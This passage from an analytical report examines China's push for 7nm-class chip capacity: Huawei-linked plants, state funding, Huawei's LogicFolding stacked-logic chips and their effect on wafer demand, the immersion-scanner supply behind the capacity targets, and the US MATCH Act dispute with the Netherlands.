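| Three unnamed plants | Dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, with one due to start in 2025 and two in 2026, according to the Financial Times | Names, owners, and whether any has started |
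| JHICC | Test site for Chinese equipment and materials, according to Nikkei Asia | Whether it makes advanced chips itself |

PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao could be two of the three plants in the Financial Times' report, but neither newspaper's account establishes this. It is also unclear whether Dongguan Guangmao runs the "Huawei plant in Dongguan" that, according to CSIS, gave up American machines to SMIC around the start of 2025. If it does, Huawei put SMIC's existing lines ahead of its own new one and then had to find replacements for the machines.

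None of the reports gives an output figure for any of these plants. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia wrote that the Huawei-linked chipmakers in southern China were "gearing up" to make chips, though the first plant described by the Financial Times should already have been in production by then. In October *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, still described Huawei as beginning to set up manufacturing sites. Either the plants were behind schedule or they had started production without anyone reporting it.

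The Financial Times' sources thought that the three plants together could exceed the capacity of SMIC's comparable lines. If the plants reach that capacity, China could meet its national target of 100,000 wafers with little more from SMIC, but if they are still pilot lines, SMIC has to supply nearly all of the increase.

Ownership of the Huawei-linked plants is mostly inferred. Huawei has denied planning plants of its own, while SemiAnalysis believes that it owns and operates them. Nikkei Asia uses the looser words "linked" and "supported". Huawei has a motive to keep the plants formally separate, because suppliers can sell more freely to a company that isn't on an export-control list than to one that Huawei controls, but this motive doesn't show that Huawei owns them. Huawei could also direct a plant without owning shares, by being its main customer, supplying engineers and lending designs.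 Whether Huawei owns the plants or only directs them makes little difference to a wafer count. It matters mainly to export-control officials, who have to decide whether a sale to one of these companies is a sale to Huawei.

JHICC, a former memory-chip maker that the US has blacklisted, now lets Chinese suppliers test their machines and materials on a working production line. New toolmakers need such a site because damage from a poor machine often appears only after the wafer has gone through many further steps. Busy foundries are reluctant to risk their customers' wafers on trials. JHICC may therefore help other plants expand without adding any advanced wafers of its own.

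### The state's part

The Chinese state influences the expansion as an owner, an investor and a regulator of demand. *收购华力微！“半导体巨头”华虹宏力股本完成变更，12英寸产能迎来补强* (黄, 2026) identifies the Shanghai government's state-assets commission as Hua Hong's ultimate controller. Nikkei Asia's sources said that governments had demanded Hua Hong's help with advanced chips, and those demands were partly a shareholder's instructions to its own company.

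The central government invests mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which has had three rounds. The third, from May 2024, amounts to $47.5 billion and invests in SMIC and Chinese equipment makers, according to Jordamøn. The second round sold its stake in Huali Microelectronics to Hua Hong for shares worth 869 million yuan. Hua Hong paid the full price of 8.27 billion yuan in new shares, so the deal rearranged stakes among Hua Hong's parent, the national fund and two other chip investment funds but, unlike the later share sale, brought in no cash.

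Cities also contribute money, usually in exchange for shares. Hua Hong and a subsidiary are contributing 51% of the $4.17 billion in capital for the third Wuxi plant. An investment company backed by Wuxi's state-owned firms is paying $834 million for 20%, a Beijing investment fund $626 million for 15%, and a state policy-finance company $584 million for 14%. This gives Hua Hong control of the plant for about half of its capital. The same Wuxi investors had put 5.8 billion yuan into the previous phase. Dongguan's support for Guangmao may follow a similar pattern, but nobody has published the terms.

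Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local authorities also help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the server maker Sugon, and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Rationing makes sense given that Liang and Li counted fifteen companies competing for SMIC's 7nm lines in July. It also means that a designer willing to pay more may still be turned away.

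Jordamøn reports that Shanghai and other cities have begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers, and that customs officers received orders in January 2026 to block imports of Nvidia's H200. New American restrictions that took effect on 19 November also pushed buyers towards Chinese chips. Industry insiders told Yicai Global (*Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026) that the effect on China's supply of AI chips would depend partly on whether domestic manufacturers had enough capacity. A new 7nm line in China will therefore have customers even if its chips are expensive and its yield is low.

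Money also looks like a smaller obstacle than it would be for a private company. The third Wuxi plant needs about $76,000 of capital for each wafer of monthly capacity. At that rate, capacity for 500,000 wafers a month would take $38 billion, less than the third national fund alone. This is a minimum, since a plant usually also borrows, and a 7nm line needs many more machines per wafer than a mature one. Even at four times the cost, the total would be about $150 billion over five years, while Goldman Sachs expects China's chip investment to reach $82 billion in 2030 alone. The state could probably finance the plants if they can obtain the machines.

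## May to December 2026: Huawei's plan to stack logic chips

SMIC's N+3 process is already close to the practical limits of multi-patterning in several layers, according to STEEL Team and colleagues, so Huawei is looking for other ways to improve its chips. In late May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, told a circuits conference in Shanghai that the company would stack two layers of logic. A phone with such a chip followed in September. Stacking fits more transistors into a chip's footprint. But each chip needs silicon from two wafers, so the design could increase the number of wafers China needs.

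### Shorter delays instead of smaller features

*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He Tingbo, 2026) argues that smaller transistors were useful mainly because they made chips faster, and that designers should now try to increase speed directly. The paper calls this the Tau scaling law, after the Greek letter τ, the usual symbol for the time a circuit takes to respond to a signal. Designers can reduce τ in a transistor, along a wire, between a processor and its memory, or across a whole data centre.

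The law is closer to a management target than to a law of physics. Under it, τ falls by a factor of α with each generation, but α depends on the product. He Tingbo puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 a year for AI systems.

A wire's delay depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance, which is the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt. Resistance and capacitance both grow in proportion to length, so a wire half as long has about a quarter of the delay. Designers can speed up a long wire by adding amplifiers called buffers, but these take up space and use power.

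Wire delay limits a processor's clock speed. At each clock tick, small memory cells called flip-flops release their values into chains of logic gates, and the results must reach the next flip-flops before the following tick. The slowest chain, called the critical path, sets the circuit's maximum clock speed.

### How LogicFolding works

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for shortening these paths by dividing a circuit between two layers of transistors:

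1. Designers assign the gates and memory of a block to an upper and a lower layer, so that parts that exchange many signals sit above one another.
2. The foundry makes each layer on its own wafer, with its own transistors and wiring. The two wafers can use different processes.
3. The plant polishes both surfaces flat, leaving small copper pads exposed, and presses the wafers together with their wiring sides facing. Heat fuses the pads. Engineers call this hybrid bonding, because the insulation around the copper bonds as well.
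4. Vertical copper channels, called through-silicon vias, carry power and outside signals through the lower layer to the upper one.
5. A saw cuts the bonded pair of wafers into finished two-layer chips.

Stacking shortens wires because the circuit covers less area. If a square block is split evenly between two layers, each layer has half the area, and its sides are 29% shorter. The vertical connections between layers are tiny by comparison. He Tingbo reports about 30% less wire on a typical processor core, close to the 29% expected from this geometry, and less than half as many buffers for the clock signal.

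The pads have to be very close together, or signals must run sideways to reach one and lose the benefit. He Tingbo wants their pitch to be less than three times the top wiring layer's pitch of about 720nm. The first chip has a pad pitch of 1.5 micrometres, roughly twice the wiring's, and the wafers must line up to within half a micrometre. Huawei says there are about 50 million connections between the layers. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), only 10–15% of them carry signals. Most of the others help to distribute power.

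### Huawei's figures and roadmap

In its headline figures, Huawei compares the new phone chip with the flat Kirin 9030 Pro. Density rises from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, a gain of 54% that Huawei rounds to 55%. The fastest core's maximum clock speed rises 13%, from 2.75 to 3.1GHz.

The other headline figure, 41%, changed meaning between versions of the paper. In May it was a gain in energy efficiency, which would cut power by 29% for the same work. In the July abstract of He Tingbo's *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems*, it was a cut in power at equal performance, which is a 69% gain in efficiency.

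Test data in the July version make the larger gain plausible. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the core ran at 0.9 volts, down from 1.1. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage accounts for a 33% cut in power, and shorter wires could account for the rest. Lower voltage also makes gates slower, but shorter paths reduce signal delay enough to allow for this.

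Huawei's density figures are inflated, though the gain is less so. Huawei calculates density by dividing two transistors by the area of the smallest possible cell. With the N+3 dimensions that STEEL Team and colleagues measured, this formula gives 154 million, almost exactly Huawei's figure for the flat chip. Using a more realistic mix of circuits, they get 113 million. The consultant Wu Zihao, cited in Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), calculates that Huawei's formula adds 35.7%, and puts the stacked chip at 175 million. The same correction applies to both chips, so it doesn't change the 54% gain.

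Huawei expects chips to match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031. TSMC and Intel aim to reach that density with real 1.4nm processes in 2028 and 2029, according to All About Industries. Using the stricter measure, STEEL Team and colleagues interpret Huawei's roadmap as implying 215 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 and 295 million in 2031. They think the increase to 295 million would need a third layer, some use of EUV or much denser DUV patterning. The same measure gives 460 million for AMD's stacked MI450X accelerator in 2026.

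He Tingbo's paper has density passing 400 million on Huawei's measure by 2031 in one passage, but gives 2035 for a similar figure in another.

Huawei plans phone processors that run at 3.39GHz in 2027, 3.71GHz in 2028 and 4GHz in 2029. It had working silicon for the 2027 chip by May, but the later two were still designs. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei will first use LogicFolding in an AI chip around 2030, with the Ascend 990, while earlier Ascends rely on more established packaging.

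Huawei has a particular reason to want stacked AI chips, because the connections to memory and other chips sit along the edge of a flat die. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the die's computing area but only doubles the length of its edge. Stacking would let some of those connections use the face of the die. But if the Ascend 990 arrives on schedule, LogicFolding will have little effect on the number of AI chips China gets from its wafers before 2030.

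### What the autumn 2026 Kirin contains

Huawei launched the chip as the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Huawei says the phone performs 42% better than its predecessor, which had a Kirin 9020 made on the older N+2 process. Part of the gain therefore comes from the move to N+3 and not from stacking.

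The Mate 90 phones followed on 1 October, but most do not have the new chip. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) describes all their processors as based on the Tau law. Yet the standard model uses the Kirin 9030, which STEEL Team and colleagues found to be an ordinary flat chip, and the Mate 90 Pro uses a Kirin 9035. In the main range, only the Pro Max has the Kirin 9050 Pro. The Pro Max costs 9,499 yuan, while the cheapest Mate 90 costs 5,999.

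Teardowns confirm that the chip has two layers. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Kurnal Insights photographed two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 mm². The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice a chip open. Geekerwan judged that the computing die was made on N+3 and the lower die, which holds cache memory and input-output circuits, on N+2, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias, and the clearance around them takes up about 8% of the lower die.

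The chip's layout is less radical than the theory behind it. Each major block spans both dies, but in the fastest core most of the execution units are on top and the caches underneath. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die, though Huawei's connections are much denser. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) asks how much logic the chip really stacks, given that its lower die is mostly cache and input-output. He Tingbo warned in May that the first version would be conservative, folding only selected critical paths.

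### What stacking does to wafer demand

Huawei measures density per square millimetre of footprint, but a foundry has to process every layer. Density would double if both layers were as dense as the flat chip. It rises by only 54%, so each layer holds on average 23% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the flat chip. A stacked chip therefore needs 30% more silicon for the same number of transistors.

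The July paper's "core die area" figure leads to a similar result. TechSoda reports that this area fell to 62.5% of the previous generation's and counts the reduction as a manufacturing advantage, but two layers of that size have a combined area of 125% of the previous generation's.

Defects add to the cost. Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them, so it cannot pick out good dies and pair them with other good dies. A flaw in either layer can ruin the chip, and so can a failed bond. With Y₁ and Y₂ as the yields of the layers and B as the yield of the bonding, the overall yield is

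Y = Y₁ × Y₂ × B

The table compares the flat 140 mm² Kirin 9030 with two stacked designs. The first has the same transistors at Huawei's claimed density, which makes each layer 91 mm². The second is the actual Kirin 9050 Pro. The calculation uses the simple yield formula and assumes 95% of bonds succeed. At 0.4 defects per cm², the flat chip's yield is 57%, within the range CSIS gives for SMIC's phone chips.

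| | Flat Kirin 9030 | Same transistors, stacked | Kirin 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon per chip | 140 mm² | 182 mm² | 241 mm² |
| Die positions on a wafer | 449 | 705 | 525 |
| Working chips per wafer processed, at 0.1 defects per cm² | 390 | 279 | 196 |
| Working chips per wafer processed, at 0.4 defects per cm² | 256 | 161 | 95 |

Stacking the same transistors takes 40% more wafers per working chip at the lower defect density and 59% more at the higher one. Even with perfect bonding, it would take 33% more at the lower density. The Kirin 9050 Pro takes 2.0 to 2.7 times as many wafers as the flat chip, partly because Huawei also gave it a larger graphics processor and more cache.

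He Tingbo reports higher yields. She puts bonding yield at about 100%, because spare connections replace faulty ones, and said in May that the new chip's overall yield was already slightly above its predecessor's. In this model, the average defect density would have to be 42% lower for the 9050 Pro to match the flat chip's yield. This is possible, since N+2 is a mature process and spare memory cells can often replace faulty ones in a cache. But Huawei has published no yield figures, and even at equal yield it would get far fewer chips per wafer.

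At the higher defect density, switching ten million phones a year from the flat chip to the 9050 Pro would raise demand from about 3,200 wafers a month to 8,800. The increase is 5–6% of China's nearer target of 100,000 wafers. Actual demand is probably lower while Huawei keeps the chip for its most expensive phones. Both dies still count as 7nm-class, and the lower one uses N+2 capacity that designers of AI chips also want.

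Stacking could still save advanced wafers if an older production line made the lower layer. If a 14nm plant could make that layer at the same size and yield, each advanced wafer would be enough for about 558 of the stacked chips in the middle column, instead of 390 flat ones. The real saving would be smaller because memory cells are larger at 14nm, so less cache would fit.

A plant could also test dies first and bond only the good ones. In this example, that would save wafers once defects exceed about 0.6 per cm² for the phone chip, or 0.11 for a 665 mm² AI die. But Huawei can get most of the same benefit by placing smaller AI dies side by side, as it does in the Ascend 950, without using 30% more silicon. TechSoda also quotes B.W. Yang, an engineering professor, as saying that equipment for bonding individual dies is under stricter export controls than equipment for bonding whole wafers.

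Lastly, a stacked chip could do enough extra work that customers need fewer chips. This does not help with phones, which need one processor each. It could help in data centres, but only if the work per chip rose by more than the 40 to 59% increase in wafers. Huawei reports only a 13% higher clock speed for its phone processor.

### Heat, cost and novelty

Two layers of transistors produce heat in the space of one, and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other. In September He Tingbo addressed this concern in a paper titled *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* According to TrendForce, the paper reports that at equal performance, power fell by 41% in the main processor core, 58% in the graphics processor and 66% in the neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI software on the phone. She attributes the savings to moving data over shorter distances.

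The NPU figures suggest another cause, which is that Huawei kept the unit cool largely by using more silicon and running it slowly. The unit did the same work at a 63% lower frequency, so it must do about 2.7 times as much per clock cycle, presumably with many more computing circuits. Its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, enough by itself to cut power by 58%. Power density fell by 73%, more than power did, which implies that the unit's footprint grew by about a quarter even with a second layer available. This is a sensible choice for a phone, but it uses more wafer area, which is a drawback when wafers are scarce.

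He Tingbo concedes that power could rise if designers use all the time they save to raise clock speeds. Phone results are also limited evidence for AI accelerators, which use hundreds of times as much power and run close to full load for long periods.

In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights dismisses LogicFolding as a new name for advanced packaging and says that stacked logic has made little progress in five decades because of its cost and heat. Caixin notes that LogicFolding resembles a stacking technology that TSMC proposed in 2018 and put into mass production in 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considers Huawei's approach sound but no threat to TSMC.

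He Tingbo's only statement about cost is that the roadmap is economically viable. Huawei argues that its design is new because it splits individual logic blocks between layers, whereas earlier products mostly stacked whole blocks or caches. The shipped chip does this only in part. Bernstein's analysts were more impressed than Hutcheson and called it an underrated breakthrough that cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. According to Downing, Bloomberg reported in October that Qualcomm would license the LogicFolding patents. The deal suggests that the patents have commercial value, though companies also buy licences to avoid lawsuits.

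Further folding depends heavily on design software. Existing programs arrange circuits on a flat surface, while full LogicFolding needs software that can place each cell on either layer and check the timing of paths that cross between two wafers. Those wafers may come from different batches, with transistors that run at slightly different speeds. Huawei has its own preliminary tools, and researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype. He Tingbo calls such software the most important investment of the next decade.

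## The chipmaking equipment that the targets depend on

A chip plant can process only as many wafers as its scarcest type of machine allows. China probably has enough immersion scanners for its nearer target of 100,000 wafers a month. Reaching 600,000 would probably take more than a hundred extra scanners, and no Chinese company yet makes them in volume. A shortage of other machines or spare parts could also keep China from reaching either target. In December 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would restrict sales of new scanners to China and servicing of those already there.

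### How many scanners the targets need

The number of scanners depends on how many exposures the plants have to make and how many one machine can make:

scanners = (wafers per month × immersion exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × availability)

Availability is the share of the time that a scanner spends exposing wafers for sale. A month has 730 hours on average. Chipmakers do not publish the other inputs, so the middle case in the table rests on three assumptions:

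- Each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. A chip with eight dense layers that take four exposures each, and eight easier layers that take one each, would need that many.
- A scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour. ASML rates its NXT:1980 series at 275 or more, but layers that need very careful alignment take longer.
- Availability is 80%. Maintenance, test wafers, repeated exposures and waiting for work take up the rest.

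The other two cases change all three assumptions at once.

| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion exposures per wafer (assumed) | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Wafers per hour (assumed) | 250 | 200 | 150 |
| Availability (assumed) | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Wafers per month that one scanner can support | 5,475 | 2,920 | 1,278 |
| Scanners for 100,000 wafers a month | 19 | 35 | 79 |
| Scanners for 600,000 wafers a month | 110 | 206 | 470 |

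China has far more scanners than the nearer target requires. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, puts the number of DUV scanners in Chinese plants at more than 300, but does not separate immersion scanners from dry ones, which have no water under the lens and print coarser patterns. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which makes the case for the bill, says that China has imported "hundreds" of immersion scanners from the Netherlands. If the number is 200, the nearer target would require less than a fifth of them in the middle case and two-fifths in the unfavourable one. The 2030 target would require all of them even in the middle case.

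Many of these scanners are already used to make 28nm chips and memory. SemiAnalysis expected the memory maker CXMT to have a capacity of 257,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 490,000 in 2030. At an assumed 15 immersion exposures per wafer, CXMT alone would need about 33 scanners in 2026 and 63 in 2030.

SMIC owns a good part of the equipment that the nearer target needs. CSIS's sources counted enough scanners at SMIC's two Shanghai plants to make 85,000 wafers a month. The same scanners would support fewer wafers if both plants made 7nm chips, which take more exposures than 14nm chips.

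Going from 100,000 to 600,000 wafers a month would take another 171 scanners in the middle case, or about 43 a year from 2027 to 2030. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. At an assumed $80 million each, that sum would buy about 160 immersion scanners, or around 70 a year. China could therefore add 43 a year if it kept spending at that rate and put about 60% of the money into immersion scanners for 7nm-class plants. In the unfavourable case it would need 98 a year, more than the roughly 70 that all of that spending would buy.

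### Why scanners are not enough

SMIC's main 7nm plant had more scanners than it could use in 2024 because it lacked other machines, and the company had a similar problem in early 2026. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said SMIC had bought key machines before their supporting equipment because of "the impact of external factors," according to Tom's Hardware.

Zhao did not name the machines or the external factors. Export controls are the most likely cause, because they give a chipmaker reason to buy first the machines it expects to lose access to soonest. Tom's Hardware presumed that the idle machines were advanced and thought that SMIC's growth in 2026 might be mainly at older nodes. SMIC added about as much total capacity as Zhao forecast, so the missing equipment did not stop it from expanding, though it may have changed which chips the new lines could make.

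Multi-patterning makes such mismatches more likely because it adds more work for etching and deposition machines than for scanners. A layer printed with one exposure needs one main etch. Double patterning with spacers needs at least four, plus a deposition to grow the spacers. Quadruple patterning, which SMIC uses for the lowest wires in N+3, needs at least six etches and two depositions. Each cut through the finished lines adds another etch.

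Inspection machines detect defects, and metrology machines measure line widths and how well each layer lines up with the one beneath it. A plant with too few of these machines can maintain its wafer output by checking fewer wafers, but its yield would fall because engineers would take longer to find the step causing the errors.

American companies are strong in etching and deposition, and KLA, also American, specialises in inspection and metrology. Because of the US controls, SMIC has had to get these machines from old stock, other Chinese chipmakers, Japanese suppliers such as Tokyo Electron, and Chinese toolmakers.

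### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

The Chinese government is trying to give domestic toolmakers more customers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking state approval for new capacity had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. The government had not published the rule, and officials relaxed it for advanced lines because Chinese suppliers could not yet provide everything those lines needed. The rule should still help advanced plants eventually, because toolmakers can improve their machines on mature lines first.

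Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, says their machines meet or nearly meet the standard that advanced chips require. The machines may process fewer wafers an hour than foreign ones, and Chinese companies would struggle to replace whole fleets of Tokyo Electron machines quickly. Slower machines are a smaller problem for China than for TSMC because a state-backed plant can buy more of them, though the extra machines take up more cleanroom space.

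High-end metrology is weaker, and Hsiao lists it with lithography among the areas where China's gap with foreign suppliers matters most. Chinese plants can get by for a time with the American machines they already own, but a sixfold increase in wafers between the two targets would need many new ones.

Huawei created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign companies' machines, according to SemiAnalysis. Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of equipment by September 2025, partly to use in its plants and partly to take apart and imitate. SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion by then, and SemiAnalysis thought the money was going into plants dedicated to Huawei and staffed by its employees. This arrangement lets SiCarrier's engineers test a machine on a production line and change it the same week, which an independent supplier can rarely do. SiCarrier also helped Hua Hong's contract chipmaking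 business develop its 7nm process. How well SiCarrier's machines work in volume production is not publicly known.

News reports often make China's position in lithography look stronger than it is by treating "DUV" as a single technology. The Chinese DUV machine with the best record is a dry one. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's leading lithography company, displayed a model of its next-generation dry machine at a trade fair in November 2026. SMEE said that several units were running at leading Chinese logic and memory plants, with a total output of more than 10 million wafers and an operating rate above 92%, according to Ma.

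A lithography machine handles the same wafer many times, and a toolmaker would normally count each pass. If SMEE did so, and its machines run as fast as the scanner in the middle case, ten million passes would take one machine only about seven years, or three or four machines about two years. SMEE itself reported these figures, in a state newspaper. Even so, they are for a machine that customers use for production, which is a step beyond a laboratory trial.

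A dry machine cannot take over the densest layers. Air limits the lens to a numerical aperture of about 0.93, compared with 1.35 with water. With 193nm light, the smallest pitch a dry machine can print in one exposure is 193/(2 × 0.93), or about 104nm, compared with 71nm for immersion. Some of SMIC's middle wiring layers have a pitch of 80 to 82nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure but a dry one cannot. Double patterning would halve the dry machine's pitch to only 52nm, so the 40nm-pitch wires of N+2 would need quadruple patterning, whereas double patterning is enough with immersion. The cuts would also need more masks.

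Chipmakers can still use SMEE's dry machine for a 7nm-class chip's coarser layers, such as the upper wiring. They normally use dry machines for those layers, so SMEE's replaces few immersion scanners, but it removes a need to import dry ones. In Ma's article, Xiang Ligang, the head of a Beijing research institute, cites the mass production of Chinese lithography equipment as evidence that the industry is scaling up. He thinks the gap with the international frontier "is no longer wide", but SMEE's dry machine does not support that conclusion for 7nm chips.

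A Chinese immersion scanner would matter far more. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was for 28nm chips, and SMIC hoped to reach 7nm with multi-patterning, as it does with ASML's scanners. Even if the trial succeeded, a Chinese company would have to go from a test machine to large-scale production almost at once to supply the 43 scanners a year that the 2030 target needs in the middle case.

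Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. One EUV exposure can replace several immersion exposures, so a reliable machine would greatly reduce the number of scanners and etching machines needed per wafer. But if the first working chip is made in 2028 or 2030, EUV machines would come too late to equip plants that have to be running by the end of 2030.

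### Keeping foreign machines running

China's existing scanners need constant servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk. American toolmakers cannot service machines at China's advanced plants, but Dutch and Japanese ones still can, even models that they can no longer sell there.

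ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected machines would be unusable within a year if toolmakers such as ASML stopped servicing them, but it does not expect plants to come to a halt. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and live in China, and some already work for Chinese subcontractors. If ASML withdrew, chipmakers could hire these engineers, probably at higher salaries.

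Parts would be harder to replace than people. An immersion scanner's laser wears out, and the replacements come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised sellers already trade in copied parts. Lenses and the stages that move the wafer would presumably be even harder to replace, because they set the machine's precision. China could also repair some scanners with parts taken from others, which would work for a while but leave fewer machines running.

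SMIC has expanded its 7nm production and introduced a denser process since the US stopped American toolmakers from supporting China's advanced plants, so it has evidently managed without the manufacturers' help for its etching, deposition and inspection machines. Scanners are harder to maintain without that help, because China has no equivalent of its own and the tolerances are tighter. If a poorly maintained scanner's alignment drifts by a few nanometres, it can keep exposing wafers at full speed while more of the dies on them fail.

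If poor maintenance cut scanner availability from 80% to 50%, making 100,000 wafers a month would take 55 scanners in the middle case, and making 600,000 would take 329. China could still supply the 55 by giving its advanced plants the best machines and priority for spare parts, though this would hurt its memory and 28nm plants.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The bill is meant to make the Netherlands and Japan apply the same controls as the US. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets.

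Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted. "DUV" is too broad here, since EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) specifies immersion systems, along with repairs and technical support for equipment already delivered.

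Under the existing controls, ASML can still sell its NXT:1980 series to some Chinese plants, which could then pass the machines on to more advanced plants. A countrywide ban would prevent such transfers of new machines, because no Chinese-owned plant could buy one.

FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, explains that the bill would pressure allies by giving them 150 days to match US restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to all their chipmaking machines built with American technology. The US claimed similar jurisdiction over foreign-made goods in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

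The details have changed as the bill moved through Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a replacement text that Representative Baumgartner offered in April, gives allies 240 days and allows one extension of up to 60 days. It requires a licence for servicing any covered machine at an advanced Chinese plant, and defines servicing to include remote help, software updates, training and maintenance advice. It also covers Chinese toolmakers' plants, so SiCarrier and SMEE could lose foreign components. It exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own and operate.

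According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers under the bill. The substitute would apparently let officials stop these deliveries, because it directs agencies to consider DUV light sources, optics and lasers when listing the equipment to control. ChinaTalk also describes controls written into law as almost unchangeable, but the substitute would expire after five years. If Congress passed it around the end of 2026, it would still be in force at China's 2030 deadline.

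### The case for the bill and the objections

Supporters of the bill see immersion scanners as the one machine that China needs in quantity and cannot make. IO+ reports that FDD Action calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without the machines covered by the bill, China could not make its own chips, probably for years. His claim is more accurate for growth in production than for current production, because China already has enough scanners to make tens of thousands of 7nm-class wafers a month. Only the limits on servicing could affect those scanners.

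Another argument is fairness, since American toolmakers have given up business at China's advanced plants while Dutch and Japanese companies still earn money there. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House's China committee, adds that ASML will lose its Chinese customers anyway, because Beijing will use its machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market.

ASML draws the opposite conclusion: its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a lot to lose, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. IO+ gives estimates of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for the servicing revenue at risk and up to $9 billion for all its Chinese sales.

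Dassen could be right even though ASML has a commercial interest. China was already trying hard to replace ASML, since its EUV prototype and immersion trials began before the bill. But Chinese foundries still prefer ASML's machines when they can get them, and a ban would force them to accept early Chinese models and help improve them. The main disagreement is over how long China would take to develop a usable immersion scanner. If it takes ten years, the ban would delay China's expansion by years, but if it takes two, ASML would lose the market and the US would gain little.

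The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), it told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. It also cited economic risks, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the US should not decide export policy for Dutch companies. The Netherlands was working with the European Commission, Germany and France, and planned to ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law.

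The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both statements leave room for tighter Dutch controls, including through a deal in which the Netherlands adopts some of the restrictions under its own law.

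Allied resistance has defeated American controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk considers the present case different, because the US has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and because selling machines to China is not vital to either country's security.

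By July, China was objecting to plans to attach the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The State Council issued regulations on 7 April that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that reach unlawfully beyond their own territory. IO+ reports that new Chinese decrees threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be punished in China for obeying the US, or in the US for honouring its Chinese contracts. Beijing could also further restrict exports of critical raw materials.

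### Where the bill stood in December 2026

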